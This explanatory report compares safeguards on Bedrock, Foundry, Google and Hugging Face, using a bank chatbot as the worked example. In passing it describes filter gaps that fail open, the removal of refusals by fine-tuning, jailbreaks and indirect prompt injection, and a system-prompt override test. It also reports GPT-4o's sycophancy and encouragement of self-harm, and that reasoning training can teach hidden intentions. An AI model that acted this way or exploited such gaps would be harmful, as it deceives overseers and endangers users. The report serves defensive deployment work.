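# Cloud Platforms, Model Hubs and AI Safeguards: What Organisations Can Configure and What Developers Remain Responsible For

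## How models reach organisations and where safeguards sit

Cloud platforms and model hubs are intermediaries between the companies that train AI models and the organisations that use them. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, rents out access to models over the internet. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores model files for others to download. The choice between them affects who can put a filter in front of the model, who can monitor for misuse, and whether the model's developer can intervene after something goes wrong.

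In this report, the developer is the organisation that trained the model and first released it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or operations. Sometimes a downstream modifier comes between them and changes a model that another organisation developed, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, gives the example of Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama model, in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A safeguard is any measure for preventing or detecting harmful use or output, whether inside the model or around it.

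### Four routes

The most direct route is the developer's own API (a connection between two programs). The deployer opens an account with the developer, sends text to the model and gets text back. The model's weights, the numerical parameters that produce its answers, stay with the developer.

On a managed cloud service, the cloud company runs the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this for Bedrock. According to its *Data protection* page, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the software into an account that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to that account, so it cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and outputs. Microsoft does much the same for most outside models in Foundry. According to its *Foundry Models frequently asked questions*, the developer sets the licence terms and the price, while Microsoft hosts the model and keeps prompts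 and outputs from the developer. Microsoft may, however, give the developer a customer's contact details and volume of use. Google Cloud also offers partner companies' models as a managed service.

Some models are billed through a cloud provider but operated by their developer. With Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles sign-in, access permissions and billing, but Anthropic operates the service and processes the prompts and outputs. AWS customers can also get the same Claude model through Bedrock, which AWS operates. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on Foundry, whereas Anthropic operates Claude there.

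Where a model runs does not determine who operates it. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a "Hosted on Azure" option, under which the model runs on Microsoft's infrastructure but Anthropic still operates it. A customer who read only Microsoft's general assurance about keeping prompts from developers would wrongly assume that it covers Claude.

The remaining route is to download the weights and run them. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older version of the Foundry portal, describes two ways to do this. Microsoft can load the weights onto rented virtual machines that the customer manages, or the customer can download the model and run it anywhere, and is then responsible for the data processing. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source",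 but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most of their developers do not release the training code and data.

The same open-weight model can reach organisations by several routes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, is available on Bedrock as a managed service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is also downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, which both stores models and runs them for customers. Safeguards depend on who operates the software when a request arrives.

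### The layers a request meets

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot for its customers. The chatbot must refuse to give investment advice, mask account numbers, block abusive content and keep records for audit. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives a similar example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. Now suppose a customer types in an account number and asks whether to move the savings in it into a share fund.

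**Account vetting** comes before any request. When an organisation signs up for the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic asks for its name, type, country and intended use, and the organisation accepts Anthropic's usage policy. An acceptable use policy of this kind sets out the developer's or platform's rules on what a model may do for customers. Vetting can be stricter for some models. Anthropic lists its Mythos models in Foundry under "limited availability", for example. The bank will normally pass this layer once, and its own customers never encounter it.

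**The input filter** is the first layer to check the customer's message. A content filter is a classifier outside the model that checks prompts or outputs and can block them. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that Bedrock first checks the message against all of the deployer's policies at the same time. If any policy is triggered, the customer gets a prepared reply and the service discards anything the model has produced. The bank could define investment advice as a forbidden topic and supply the pattern of its account numbers so that the filter masks them. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes such custom patterns, as well as ready-made categories for hate, insults and violence.

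Filters make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless message that the filter blocks, such as a question about the interest rate on a savings account. A false negative is a message that the filter should have blocked but did not, such as a request for share tips in unusual wording.

The next safeguard is **the model's trained refusals**, which developers produce mostly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer and by training the model on known attacks. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* warns customers that these refusals vary between model families and even between versions of one model. They also cannot separate malicious intent from legitimate need, so a police analyst who feeds in threatening letters may get the same refusal as the person who wrote them. For the bank, trained refusals help against abuse but probably won't stop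 the model from giving investment advice, since a question about share funds is harmless in most other settings.

**The system prompt** fills some of that gap. It is a standing instruction that the deployer attaches to every conversation. It reaches the model together with the customer's message, so it works at the same time as the trained refusals. Google Cloud gives the example of telling a model not to answer questions about politics, and the bank would write a similar instruction about investments. Such an instruction is easy to add, but Google Cloud cautions that the model may not follow it and that a determined user may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the instruction.

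**The output filter** checks the model's answer before the customer sees it. If the input filter missed the question about the share fund and the model recommended one, the output filter is the last chance to stop the answer. It can replace the whole reply or mask part of it. Not every product checks both questions and answers. For example, Google's adjustable filters for its Gemini models screen only responses.

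**Abuse monitoring** analyses stored or passing traffic for misuse, often across many requests, partly because a single message can look innocent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users who break a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and ask for them in separate conversations. A filter that judges one message at a time tends to miss this. On Bedrock, AWS runs the monitoring. As of November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows AWS to store traffic to certain models for up to 30 days, without sharing it with the models' developers. For Claude in Foundry, Anthropic reviews the content that its own safety systems flag. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the operator stores no prompts or outputs after answering the request.

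The bank would be wrong to rely on any of this, because operators monitor for breaches of their own rules and the developer's, and a chatbot that recommends a share fund to a pensioner may breach neither. The bank is also responsible for its own audit records. Anthropic advises Foundry customers to keep at least a rolling 30 days of logs, and a bank's auditors may well want more. The bank also has to decide whether those logs should include the account numbers that the chatbot masks on screen.

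**Withdrawal of access** comes last and can take two forms. An operator can cut off a customer, as AWS reserves the right to do by suspending access to a model, or to Bedrock altogether, if the customer breaks the rules or ignores its questions. An operator can also withdraw or replace the model itself. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because people already have their own copies. A hub can take down a model's page, which deters casual misusers but leaves existing copies in use.

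### Who controls each layer

The table gives the usual arrangement for each route. "Platform" means the cloud company.

| Layer | Developer's own interface | Managed cloud service | Cloud listing that the developer runs | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account vetting | Developer | Platform | Developer and platform | Developer or hub at download, if anyone |
| Input filter | Developer; deployer can add its own | Platform supplies it; deployer configures it | Developer; deployer can add its own | Deployer |
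| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer at release; deployer can alter them |
| System prompt | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Output filter | Developer; deployer can add its own | Platform supplies it; deployer configures it | Developer; deployer can add its own | Deployer |
| Abuse monitoring | Developer | Platform | Developer | Deployer, if anyone |
| Withdrawal of access | Developer | Platform | Developer and platform | Nobody, for existing copies |

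Two of these entries are simplified. On a managed cloud service, the developer can attach conditions to its model that limit the platform's control. AWS, for example, checks Bedrock traffic against outside developers' use policies as well as its own. On hosted routes, deployers can sometimes alter a model's trained refusals, because some services let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have brought out harmful behaviour this way.

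The last column differs most from the rest because a content filter outside the model is a separate piece of software. The program behind the chatbot checks each customer's message with the filter before passing it to the model. Whoever runs that program can delete this step, and the model will answer as before. On a hosted service, the operator runs the program, and customers can change only the settings the operator offers. With downloaded weights, the deployer runs it. A developer can publish a good filter alongside its open-weight model. Casper and colleagues consider this valuable, but say that anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filter off.

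Trained refusals take more work to remove because they are part of the weights. People still remove them by fine-tuning, and according to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models have been altered for this purpose. They conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the process laborious.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that removing harmful material from the training data was ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than adding defences after training, though it may reduce useful abilities. This filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge, such as dangerous biology, than for narrow habits of behaviour. For models that organisations download, it is almost the only safeguard that has to come from the developer.

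The safeguards a model hub can apply depend on whether it runs a model for users or offers it for download. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with the software-hosting company GitHub, distinguishes between these two services. A hub that runs a model can monitor its users much as a cloud company would. If users download the model instead, monitoring may be infeasible, and the hub is left to act on reports of abuse and police uploads.

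The same document distinguishes misuse, which is deliberate, from reckless use, which comes from ignorance or poor guidance. This distinction matters for reading the table. Easily deleted filters are a concern when people want harmful output, but the bank wants its filters. Its risk with downloaded weights is that its engineers will leave a filter out or set it up badly, and that no operator further up the chain can notice.

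### Three questions and the evidence for them

Safeguards raise three separate questions: how easily an organisation can add them, whether organisations actually do, and how well the safeguards work once in place. A safeguard that is easy to add may still go unused or work poorly. For example, a bank's engineers might be able to switch on a topic filter in an afternoon but never do so. Or they might switch it on and find that it misses every customer who asks about "growing my money" instead of "investing".

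Product documentation is good evidence of which settings exist and who operates a service, because customers build on it and would soon find mistakes. But vendors write it, and it does not show how many customers change the settings. Evidence of actual use has to come from surveys or measurements of deployed systems. In controlled tests, researchers assess a filter's effectiveness by running known harmful and harmless messages through it and counting the errors, though a filter that does well on a researcher's test set may do worse on messages from a bank's customers. Case reports can show how a safeguard failed or worked in one organisation, but not how often that happens.

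Laws and contracts settle part of what the developer remains responsible for. The rest is open to argument about who ought to answer for a safeguard that several parties could have supplied. Technical facts constrain that argument but do not decide it. A developer cannot monitor traffic it never sees, but it did choose how to release the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the related point that effective safeguards do not ensure safety by themselves, because "adoption and implementation can vary across developers and deployment contexts".

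## What cloud documentation shows about filters and defaults

The three large cloud services give new customers different levels of protection by default. Amazon Bedrock applies none of its configurable filters until the customer asks for them. Microsoft Foundry filters OpenAI's models from the first request, and a new customer cannot turn that filtering off. Google leaves its adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. If a bank built a chatbot on any of the three and kept the default settings, no filter would stop the chatbot from recommending a share fund.

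### Amazon Bedrock: a guardrail the customer builds

On Bedrock, a guardrail is a set of filters that the customer configures and stores under an identifier. AWS offers six kinds:

- Content filters look for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks (attempts to talk the model out of its instructions). The customer sets the strength of each.
- Denied topics are subjects that the customer defines and wants to keep out of the conversation.
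- Word filters catch exact words or phrases, such as profanity or a competitor's name.
- Sensitive information filters block or mask personal details, using AWS's detectors or a pattern that the customer writes.
- Contextual grounding checks compare an answer with a source document and flag claims that the source does not support.
- Automated Reasoning checks test an answer against a set of logical rules.

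An engineer at the bank would create a guardrail in the AWS console and enter the denied topic, the account-number pattern and the message that customers see when the guardrail blocks something. The engineer can try out settings on a working draft in a test window before saving a version. The chatbot's program must then include the guardrail's identifier and version in its requests. If it leaves them out, the model answers without a guardrail, unless an administrator has enforced one. Guardrails also do not check the reasoning text that some models produce before they answer, so customers would see that text unfiltered if the chatbot displayed it.

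The bank can use the same guardrail with a model that AWS does not host. *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a separate call that checks any text without running a model. The bank's program sends the customer's question to the guardrail, marked as input, and later sends the model's answer, marked as output. In AWS's example, a user asks how to invest for a retirement income of $5,000 a month, and the guardrail blocks the question under the topic "Fiduciary Advice". The bank's engineers would have to write the code that makes these two calls and acts on the results.

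In June 2026 AWS added a lighter version, announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). It needs no stored guardrail and only returns scores, so customers choose in their own code whether to block, retry or log. AWS designed it for agents, which may take dozens of steps to complete one request, with a different risk at each step. It covers harmful content, prompt attacks and personal information but not denied topics, so the bank could not use it to detect investment advice.

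The charges are modest. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list gives the example of a customer-support chatbot that handles 1,000 questions an hour. AWS bills text in units of up to 1,000 characters. Each 200-character question takes one unit and each 1,500-character answer takes two, for a total of 3,000 units an hour. Content filters and denied topics each cost $0.15 per 1,000 units, so together they cost $0.90 an hour, or about $650 for a month of continuous use. The bank's account-number pattern would add nothing, because AWS does not charge for custom patterns. AWS's own detectors for personal information would add $0.30 an hour.

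Whether $0.90 is a small addition depends on the model. The same hour of traffic would cost about $5.80 on Claude Sonnet 5 at its standard price, and about 24 cents on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at AWS's Sydney price. These estimates assume roughly four characters to a token (the unit of text by which AWS bills for models) and ignore the system prompt and any reasoning. The guardrail would add about 16% to the bill for Claude but cost nearly four times as much as gpt-oss-120b itself. An organisation that chose an open-weight model to save money therefore has the most reason to skip the guardrail.

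Some models and connections do not work with guardrails. As of November 2026, AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, in the edition for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, lists GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 among the unsupported models, along with several models for speech, video and search. A request to one of these models fails if it names a guardrail but succeeds without one, so an engineer under pressure to fix the error could easily remove the guardrail. The safer solution is to keep the model and check its text with the separate call.

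The other gap concerns the address the program sends its requests to. Bedrock has two, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and guardrails work only on bedrock-runtime. AWS recommends bedrock-runtime for new applications, but according to its *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, some models are available only on bedrock-mantle, as are ready-made tools such as web search. If the bank later wanted its chatbot to look up current interest rates with AWS's search tool, it would have to send those requests to an address without guardrails.

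### Enforcing a guardrail across an organisation

A large bank may have dozens of teams building on Bedrock, and any of them could forget to name a guardrail. AWS now lets an administrator apply one guardrail to the model calls of every AWS account in the organisation, whether or not the individual programs name it. The feature became generally available on 3 April 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026).

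According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, the guardrail must belong to the organisation's management account and have a fixed version, which other accounts cannot alter. The administrator gives those accounts permission to use it, then attaches a policy to the whole organisation, a unit within it or a single account. Guardrails are specific to a region, so a bank that uses Bedrock in Frankfurt and Virginia needs one in each. If the policy contains a malformed identifier, every Bedrock call in the affected accounts fails. This is safer than letting calls through unchecked, but one typing error could stop all the bank's chatbots from working, so AWS advises starting with a few accounts.

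An organisation's guardrail, an account's guardrail and the one a program specifies all take effect together. Where they overlap, the strictest setting applies, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), which dates from the preview. A team can therefore add restrictions but not relax those set above it. The bank's security department might enforce the filters for abuse and account numbers everywhere. It should probably leave the ban on investment advice to the chatbot team, because a central ban would also block an internal tool for the bank's investment advisers.

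Enforcement does not support Automated Reasoning checks. Administrators can exclude particular models from enforcement, and may have to, because under the preview rules a call to a model that could not use guardrails returned an error. AWS announced that enforcement covers all model calls on Bedrock, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of guardrails on bedrock-mantle. A bank that relies on enforcement should test whether it works at that address or block staff access to it.

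Programs can also mark parts of a message for checking, which saves money when the rest is text the bank wrote. If the administrator honours these marks, a careless or dishonest programmer can leave part of a customer's message unmarked and so unchecked. AWS's preview instructions recommended ignoring the marks for this reason, but the accompanying sample policy was set to honour them. In the released version, the guardrail checks everything unless the administrator chooses otherwise. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* adds that customers pay for each enforced guardrail. If the security department enforced content filters and the chatbot team kept its own, the bank would pay for content filtering twice, an extra $0.45 an hour at the traffic in AWS's example.

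### Microsoft Foundry: filters that start on

Microsoft sorts harmful text into four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It grades the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Foundry by default blocks anything graded medium or high, in both prompts and answers. That guide covers the older "classic" Foundry portal, but the new one keeps the same categories and levels.

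The levels depend on how the text treats its subject. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* places medical or journalistic discussion of violence at "safe", and prejudiced opinions or mild fictional violence at "low". "Medium" covers insulting or intimidating language towards an identity group and harmful instructions of moderate intensity. "High" covers explicit and severe instructions and endorsement of serious harm. A customer's message calling the bank's staff useless would probably pass the filter, because rudeness alone does not fit any of the four categories well. Bedrock has a separate filter for insults.

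Any customer can make the filters for OpenAI's models stricter, by also blocking low-severity text, or looser, by blocking only high-severity text. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off, or to have them label harmful text without blocking it. Only "managed" customers can apply, and Microsoft is not accepting new managed customers. So if the bank's fraud team wanted a model to sort threatening letters, it could loosen the filter, but the filter would still block the most explicit letters, which may matter most.

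The approval rule protects only the four harm categories. Foundry also has a filter for jailbreaks and two for protected material, meaning known text or public code that the model might reproduce. These start on, but any customer can turn them off. Three other filters start off:

- one for indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model reads;
- one for groundedness, which checks answers against source documents;
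- one for personal information in answers.

The filter for indirect attacks matters if the chatbot reads documents that customers upload, since a forged statement could contain hidden instructions.

Microsoft is more permissive with other companies' models that it sells through its serverless service, where Microsoft hosts the model and customers manage no machines. In the classic portal, these models have the same medium threshold for text, but customers can turn the filter off on the deployment page. The filter works only if the program calls the model through Microsoft's Model Inference API. A program that uses another interface gets no filtering unless its engineers add Microsoft's separate Content Safety service. Microsoft set 26 August 2026 as the retirement date for its Azure AI Inference software kit and told customers to switch to an OpenAI-style interface. Teams that have switched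 should check that their filters still run.

Other gaps depend on the type of content. Foundry does not filter audio models such as OpenAI's Whisper, or embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. Microsoft filters the text but not the images for two of Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models.

A breakdown of the filter is harder to notice. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The reply arrives with the usual success code, and only an error message in one of its data fields shows that the filter did not run. The bank's program has to check for that message and decide whether to withhold the answer.

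To set up its own filter, the bank would name it in the portal, choose thresholds for prompts and answers, optionally add a list of forbidden words and attach the filter to its model. This is no harder than building a guardrail on Bedrock, but the result suits the bank less well. None of the filters in Microsoft's configuration guide corresponds to a denied topic. A word list that blocked "share fund" would miss the same request in other words and would also block a customer who wanted to close a share fund, so the ban on investment advice would depend mainly on the system prompt. The filter for personal information checks only answers, so the account number in the customer's question would reach the model unless the bank's own program masked it first.

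A programmer can also override the bank's filter for a single request by naming another configuration in it. To limit such choices, Microsoft now offers guardrail policies that set minimum controls for a subscription (a customer's billing and access unit) or for a group of resources within it. Most users do not have permission to create these policies, so a central administrator would normally have to do it.

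Microsoft may charge separately for filtering serverless models. If the filter blocks something, the customer pays for both the check and the call to the model.

### The filters behind Microsoft's copyright commitment

Microsoft gives some customers a financial reason to keep certain filters on. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, it promises to defend customers against certain claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes this promise conditional for OpenAI's models on Azure and for other services whose safety settings customers can change.

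Two of the conditions have applied to all these services since December 2023. The customer's application must include a system prompt that instructs the model not to infringe copyright. The customer must also test the application for copied material, deal with any significant copying and keep a report that Microsoft can request if there is a claim.

For OpenAI's models, open-ended writing tools must also keep the jailbreak and protected-text filters on and set to block. Code-writing tools need the jailbreak and protected-code filters, but the code filter may label matches instead of blocking them if the customer follows the licence of any cited code.

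The bank's chatbot may not count as an open-ended writing tool, but the bank would need the prompt and the testing report either way. Because the filters are on by default, a customer who changes nothing will probably meet the filter requirement, but would still lose the protection for lack of the prompt and the tests. The bank might find this out only when a publisher sued, since Microsoft asks for proof of compliance when a customer makes a claim.

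### Google: fixed filters and optional ones

Google's filters for Gemini models are either fixed or configurable. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, customers cannot change the fixed filters, which block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. The configurable filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

The configurable filters give each answer two scores between 0 and 1 in every category. The probability score is the likelihood that the answer belongs in the category, and the severity score is how harmful it might be. Google converts each score into one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high. A mild insult might score high on probability for harassment but low on severity. An ambiguous sentence about chemicals might score low on probability but high on severity, because its less likely meaning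 would be very harmful.

Customers who use the filters choose the blocking level. When a program calls Gemini, the filter by default uses both scores and blocks an answer if either one reaches that level. The settings page in Google's web console uses only the probability score, so the same level may block less there.

One of Google's examples shows how the threshold can determine whether a filter blocks an answer. The system prompt tells Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible, and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The answer scores 0.72 for probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity, and Google grades both as medium. The filter blocks the answer because the example uses the strictest setting. The loosest setting, which blocks only answers graded high, would allow it.

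It would also get through if the customer changed nothing, because the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models is off. One code sample in the same guide still gives the default as medium, but it is probably out of date. The web console also starts at off, and according to Google's guide to Model Armor, a separate screening service, no safety filters run unless someone configures them. The bank can avoid relying on the default by setting a threshold in every request.

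When the filters are off, Google also returns no scores. The bank therefore could not choose a threshold in the natural way, by checking what a filter would have caught in a month of past conversations. Another setting returns scores without blocking anything, but Google restricts who can use it.

### Model Armor

Model Armor checks both prompts and answers, whereas Gemini's configurable filters check only answers. It looks for jailbreaks, hidden instructions, harmful content, malicious links and sensitive data. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives the setup steps as of November 2026. The bank would switch on the service, give the Agent Platform's service account permission to use it and choose the filters. It could save the filters as a template, which the program specifies in a request, or as "floor settings", which apply to a whole project.

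When the bank switches on floor settings for Gemini, they inspect traffic but don't block any of it until an administrator runs another command. This makes sense for testing, but if the bank never ran that command, customers would still see the chatbot's bad answers. To see a record of those answers, the bank must also turn on Google's logging service.

Model Armor can recognise sensitive data and produce a masked version, but it does not pass that version on to Gemini. In blocking mode it stops the whole request, so if the bank set it to recognise account numbers, a customer who typed one would get no answer. Bedrock can mask the number and still answer the question, but the bank would need its own code to do the same with Gemini.

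Like Foundry's filters, Model Armor lets requests through when it cannot check them. If the service is unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region, Gemini answers without the check. The integration also does not check uploaded files such as PDFs, though customers can send documents to Model Armor separately.

Google's layers also combine differently from those on Bedrock. A template named in a request overrides the floor settings for that request, and Gemini's configurable filters no longer apply. A request that both names a template and sets those filters returns an error. If a request sets the filters without naming a template, they run together with the floor settings, and the stricter result applies. The bank's security team would therefore have to check that each project's templates are at least as strict as the floor settings.

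Google's integration guide lists no price for Model Armor. Model Armor is free in Gemini Enterprise, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*, but Gemini Enterprise is a separate assistant product, so the same terms may not apply to the bank's chatbot.

### Claude and other partner models

Platforms differ in whether their filters cover other companies' models. Bedrock's generally do. AWS's list of unsupported models includes none of Anthropic's, so the bank could use its guardrail with Claude, as long as it used bedrock-runtime and a supported type of call.

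Microsoft's default safety filters probably do not cover Claude on Foundry, although its documentation is inconsistent. In one guide, Microsoft says its default safety settings apply to "all models" except audio ones. In another, it limits the filters to models "sold directly by Azure", which excludes Claude because Microsoft classes it as a partner model. A Microsoft template for attaching filters also suggests that Claude is not covered, since the nine companies whose models it accepts include Meta, Mistral AI and xAI but not Anthropic. Claude's exclusion would be expected, because Anthropic operates the model on Foundry.

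Claude still has some protection in Foundry. Claude Fable 5, for example, comes with Anthropic's own classifiers, which block some requests that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. They are unlikely to block a question about share funds. A bank that moves its chatbot from an OpenAI model to Claude within Foundry should assume that Microsoft's filters will no longer apply, and add a separate check before it switches.

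Google's adjustable filters and built-in connection to Model Armor are available only for Gemini. For Claude, Google adds one filter, which checks requests for images of child sexual abuse. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes this filter as separate from those Anthropic supplies with its models.

### The defaults compared

The table gives the starting position on each service. How many customers stay there is a separate question, which documentation cannot answer.

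| Service and model | Harmful-content filter at the start | Other filters at the start | Can the customer turn the harmful-content filter off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, most models | None | None from Guardrails | Yes, by not naming a guardrail, unless an administrator enforces one |
| Foundry, OpenAI text models | Blocks medium and high severity | Jailbreaks, protected text and code | Only with Microsoft's approval |
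| Foundry, other serverless text models (classic portal) | Blocks medium and high severity, through one interface only | Vary by model | Yes, with a switch |
| Foundry, Claude | Probably none from Microsoft | Anthropic's own | Not applicable |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash and later | Off | Child sexual abuse material, sensitive personal information | Already off |
| Google, Claude | None of Gemini's adjustable filters | Google's check for child abuse images, Anthropic's own | Not applicable |

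If the bank configures no filters itself, an OpenAI model on Foundry has the most protection against abusive messages. On Bedrock and Google, the chatbot would depend largely on the model's trained refusals and any monitoring by the operator. None of the default filters covers investment advice. Bedrock and Foundry do not protect account numbers by default, and Google's guide does not specify whether its fixed filter for sensitive personal information covers them.

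The default also matters after someone has set up a filter, because someone may later remove it. If an engineer removes a custom guardrail from a model on Foundry, Microsoft restores its own default. If they remove one from a program on Bedrock, the program has no guardrail unless an administrator has enforced one. If they remove the filter settings for a recent Gemini model on Google, the filter returns to its default, which is off.

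The ranking changes for an organisation that configures its own safeguards. Bedrock has the least protection by default but comes closest to what the bank wants, because its guardrails can forbid a topic and mask an account number without blocking the conversation. A bank on Foundry or Google could use these guardrails by sending its text to AWS for checking, but it would then have a second cloud supplier to pay, a short delay on each message and another company handling its customers' questions.

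## What model hubs supply and what the deployer must build

A bank that downloads an open-weight model gets a set of files, some documentation and a licence. There is no settings page for filters, so the bank's engineers have to build those and everything else around the model. Developers have made part of that work easier by publishing downloadable guard models, which check the text going into or coming out of another model. The bank still has to write the rules, run the servers and notice when a check stops working.

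### What arrives with a download

Every model on Hugging Face has its own page. The page for Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, holds the weight files, a model card, a licence tag, a discussion area and ready-made commands for running the model. A model card is the developer's description of the model, and the developer decides how much to include. The page for Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has commands for running it in four different programs, but none of these commands starts a filter.

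The licence tag is only a label, so the bank's lawyers still have to find the actual terms. Ergo's tag refers to Amazon's own licence, which KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes as generous but not open source. OpenAI's gpt-oss models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use, but OpenAI also applies a separate usage policy that the tag does not show.

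Some developers require users to fill in an access form before downloading a model's files. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must agree to share their username and email address with the developer, who can add further questions. Hugging Face's *My-Gated-Model*, a demonstration page, requires a certificate in research training. However, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that when an organisation puts a form in front of a whole collection of models, the default is to approve every request automatically. Hugging Face grants access only to individual users, not to organisations, so the developer would receive the email address of one of the bank's engineers. The developer would not learn that the engineer was building a chatbot for the bank's customers unless it had asked on the form.

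Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malicious code. The file list for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base*, for example, marks individual files "Safe". The label covers only the file's safety as software, so a model can pass the scan and still give dangerous answers or recommend share funds to pensioners. Moonshot's instructions for loading Kimi K3 with one popular library include a setting that lets code from the model's page run on the user's machine. Even with the scan, the bank's security team would want to read that code first.

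The download does not include the filters, the abuse monitoring or the account controls that a developer runs around its own service.

### What OpenAI tells deployers

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that in some settings businesses "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around the models OpenAI serves itself. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other organisations would build and maintain the systems around these models.

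OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that it cannot revoke access to gpt-oss-120b after release, so it tried to misuse the model before publishing it. Its researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained it further on expert biology data and hacking exercises. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even these versions did not reach what the company calls "High" capability for biological, chemical or cyber harm. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. These tests concern catastrophic misuse, so they don't help the bank with investment advice.

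Tests of jailbreaks and of obedience to the system prompt matter more to the bank, because its ban on investment advice depends on the system prompt. The gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, a model OpenAI kept on its own servers, but they were worse at obeying the system prompt when a user tried to override it. In one test, the system prompt forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition held, and the user tried to make the model say it anyway. o4-mini passed 92% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 78% and gpt-oss-20b 64%. OpenAI concludes that deployers may be less able to stop a jailbreak through the system prompt. It points out that deployers can fine-tune the models against attacks they encounter, but the bank would then have to train a model as well as run a chatbot.

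The gpt-oss models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI did not train them to keep unacceptable content out of this reasoning, because it had found that such training can teach a model to hide bad intentions while still acting on them. The reasoning may therefore contain language that breaks OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI tells deployers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users. The models put reasoning and answer in separate channels, so the bank's program can drop the reasoning if a programmer knows to do so.

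After the download, the bank gets no help from OpenAI, which does not support self-hosted set-ups and receives none of their data unless someone sends it. OpenAI has a form for reporting content that breaks its policies, so it could learn of a harmful answer from the bank's chatbot if a customer or employee reported it.

### Two newer releases

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company first removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. This safeguard is built into the weights, so it requires no work from the deployer. Its effect is modest, and the released model is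 still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved only 33.3%.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 imposes few duties on how deployers behave. It requires them to obey the law, but not to filter or monitor anything. Moonshot provides the model "as is", with no warranty, and accepts no liability. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement once its group's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". The bank's chatbot would not count as selling access to a model, but a large bank's app might well earn enough to have to display the name.

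Amazon's launch announcement for Ergo (2026) presents open weights as a benefit to customers, reporting that they want to control their AI and to run or customise it themselves. OpenAI describes the same arrangement as a set of tasks that pass to the deployer. Both descriptions are fair, but a manager who read only Amazon's opening paragraphs might not realise that these tasks need a budget.

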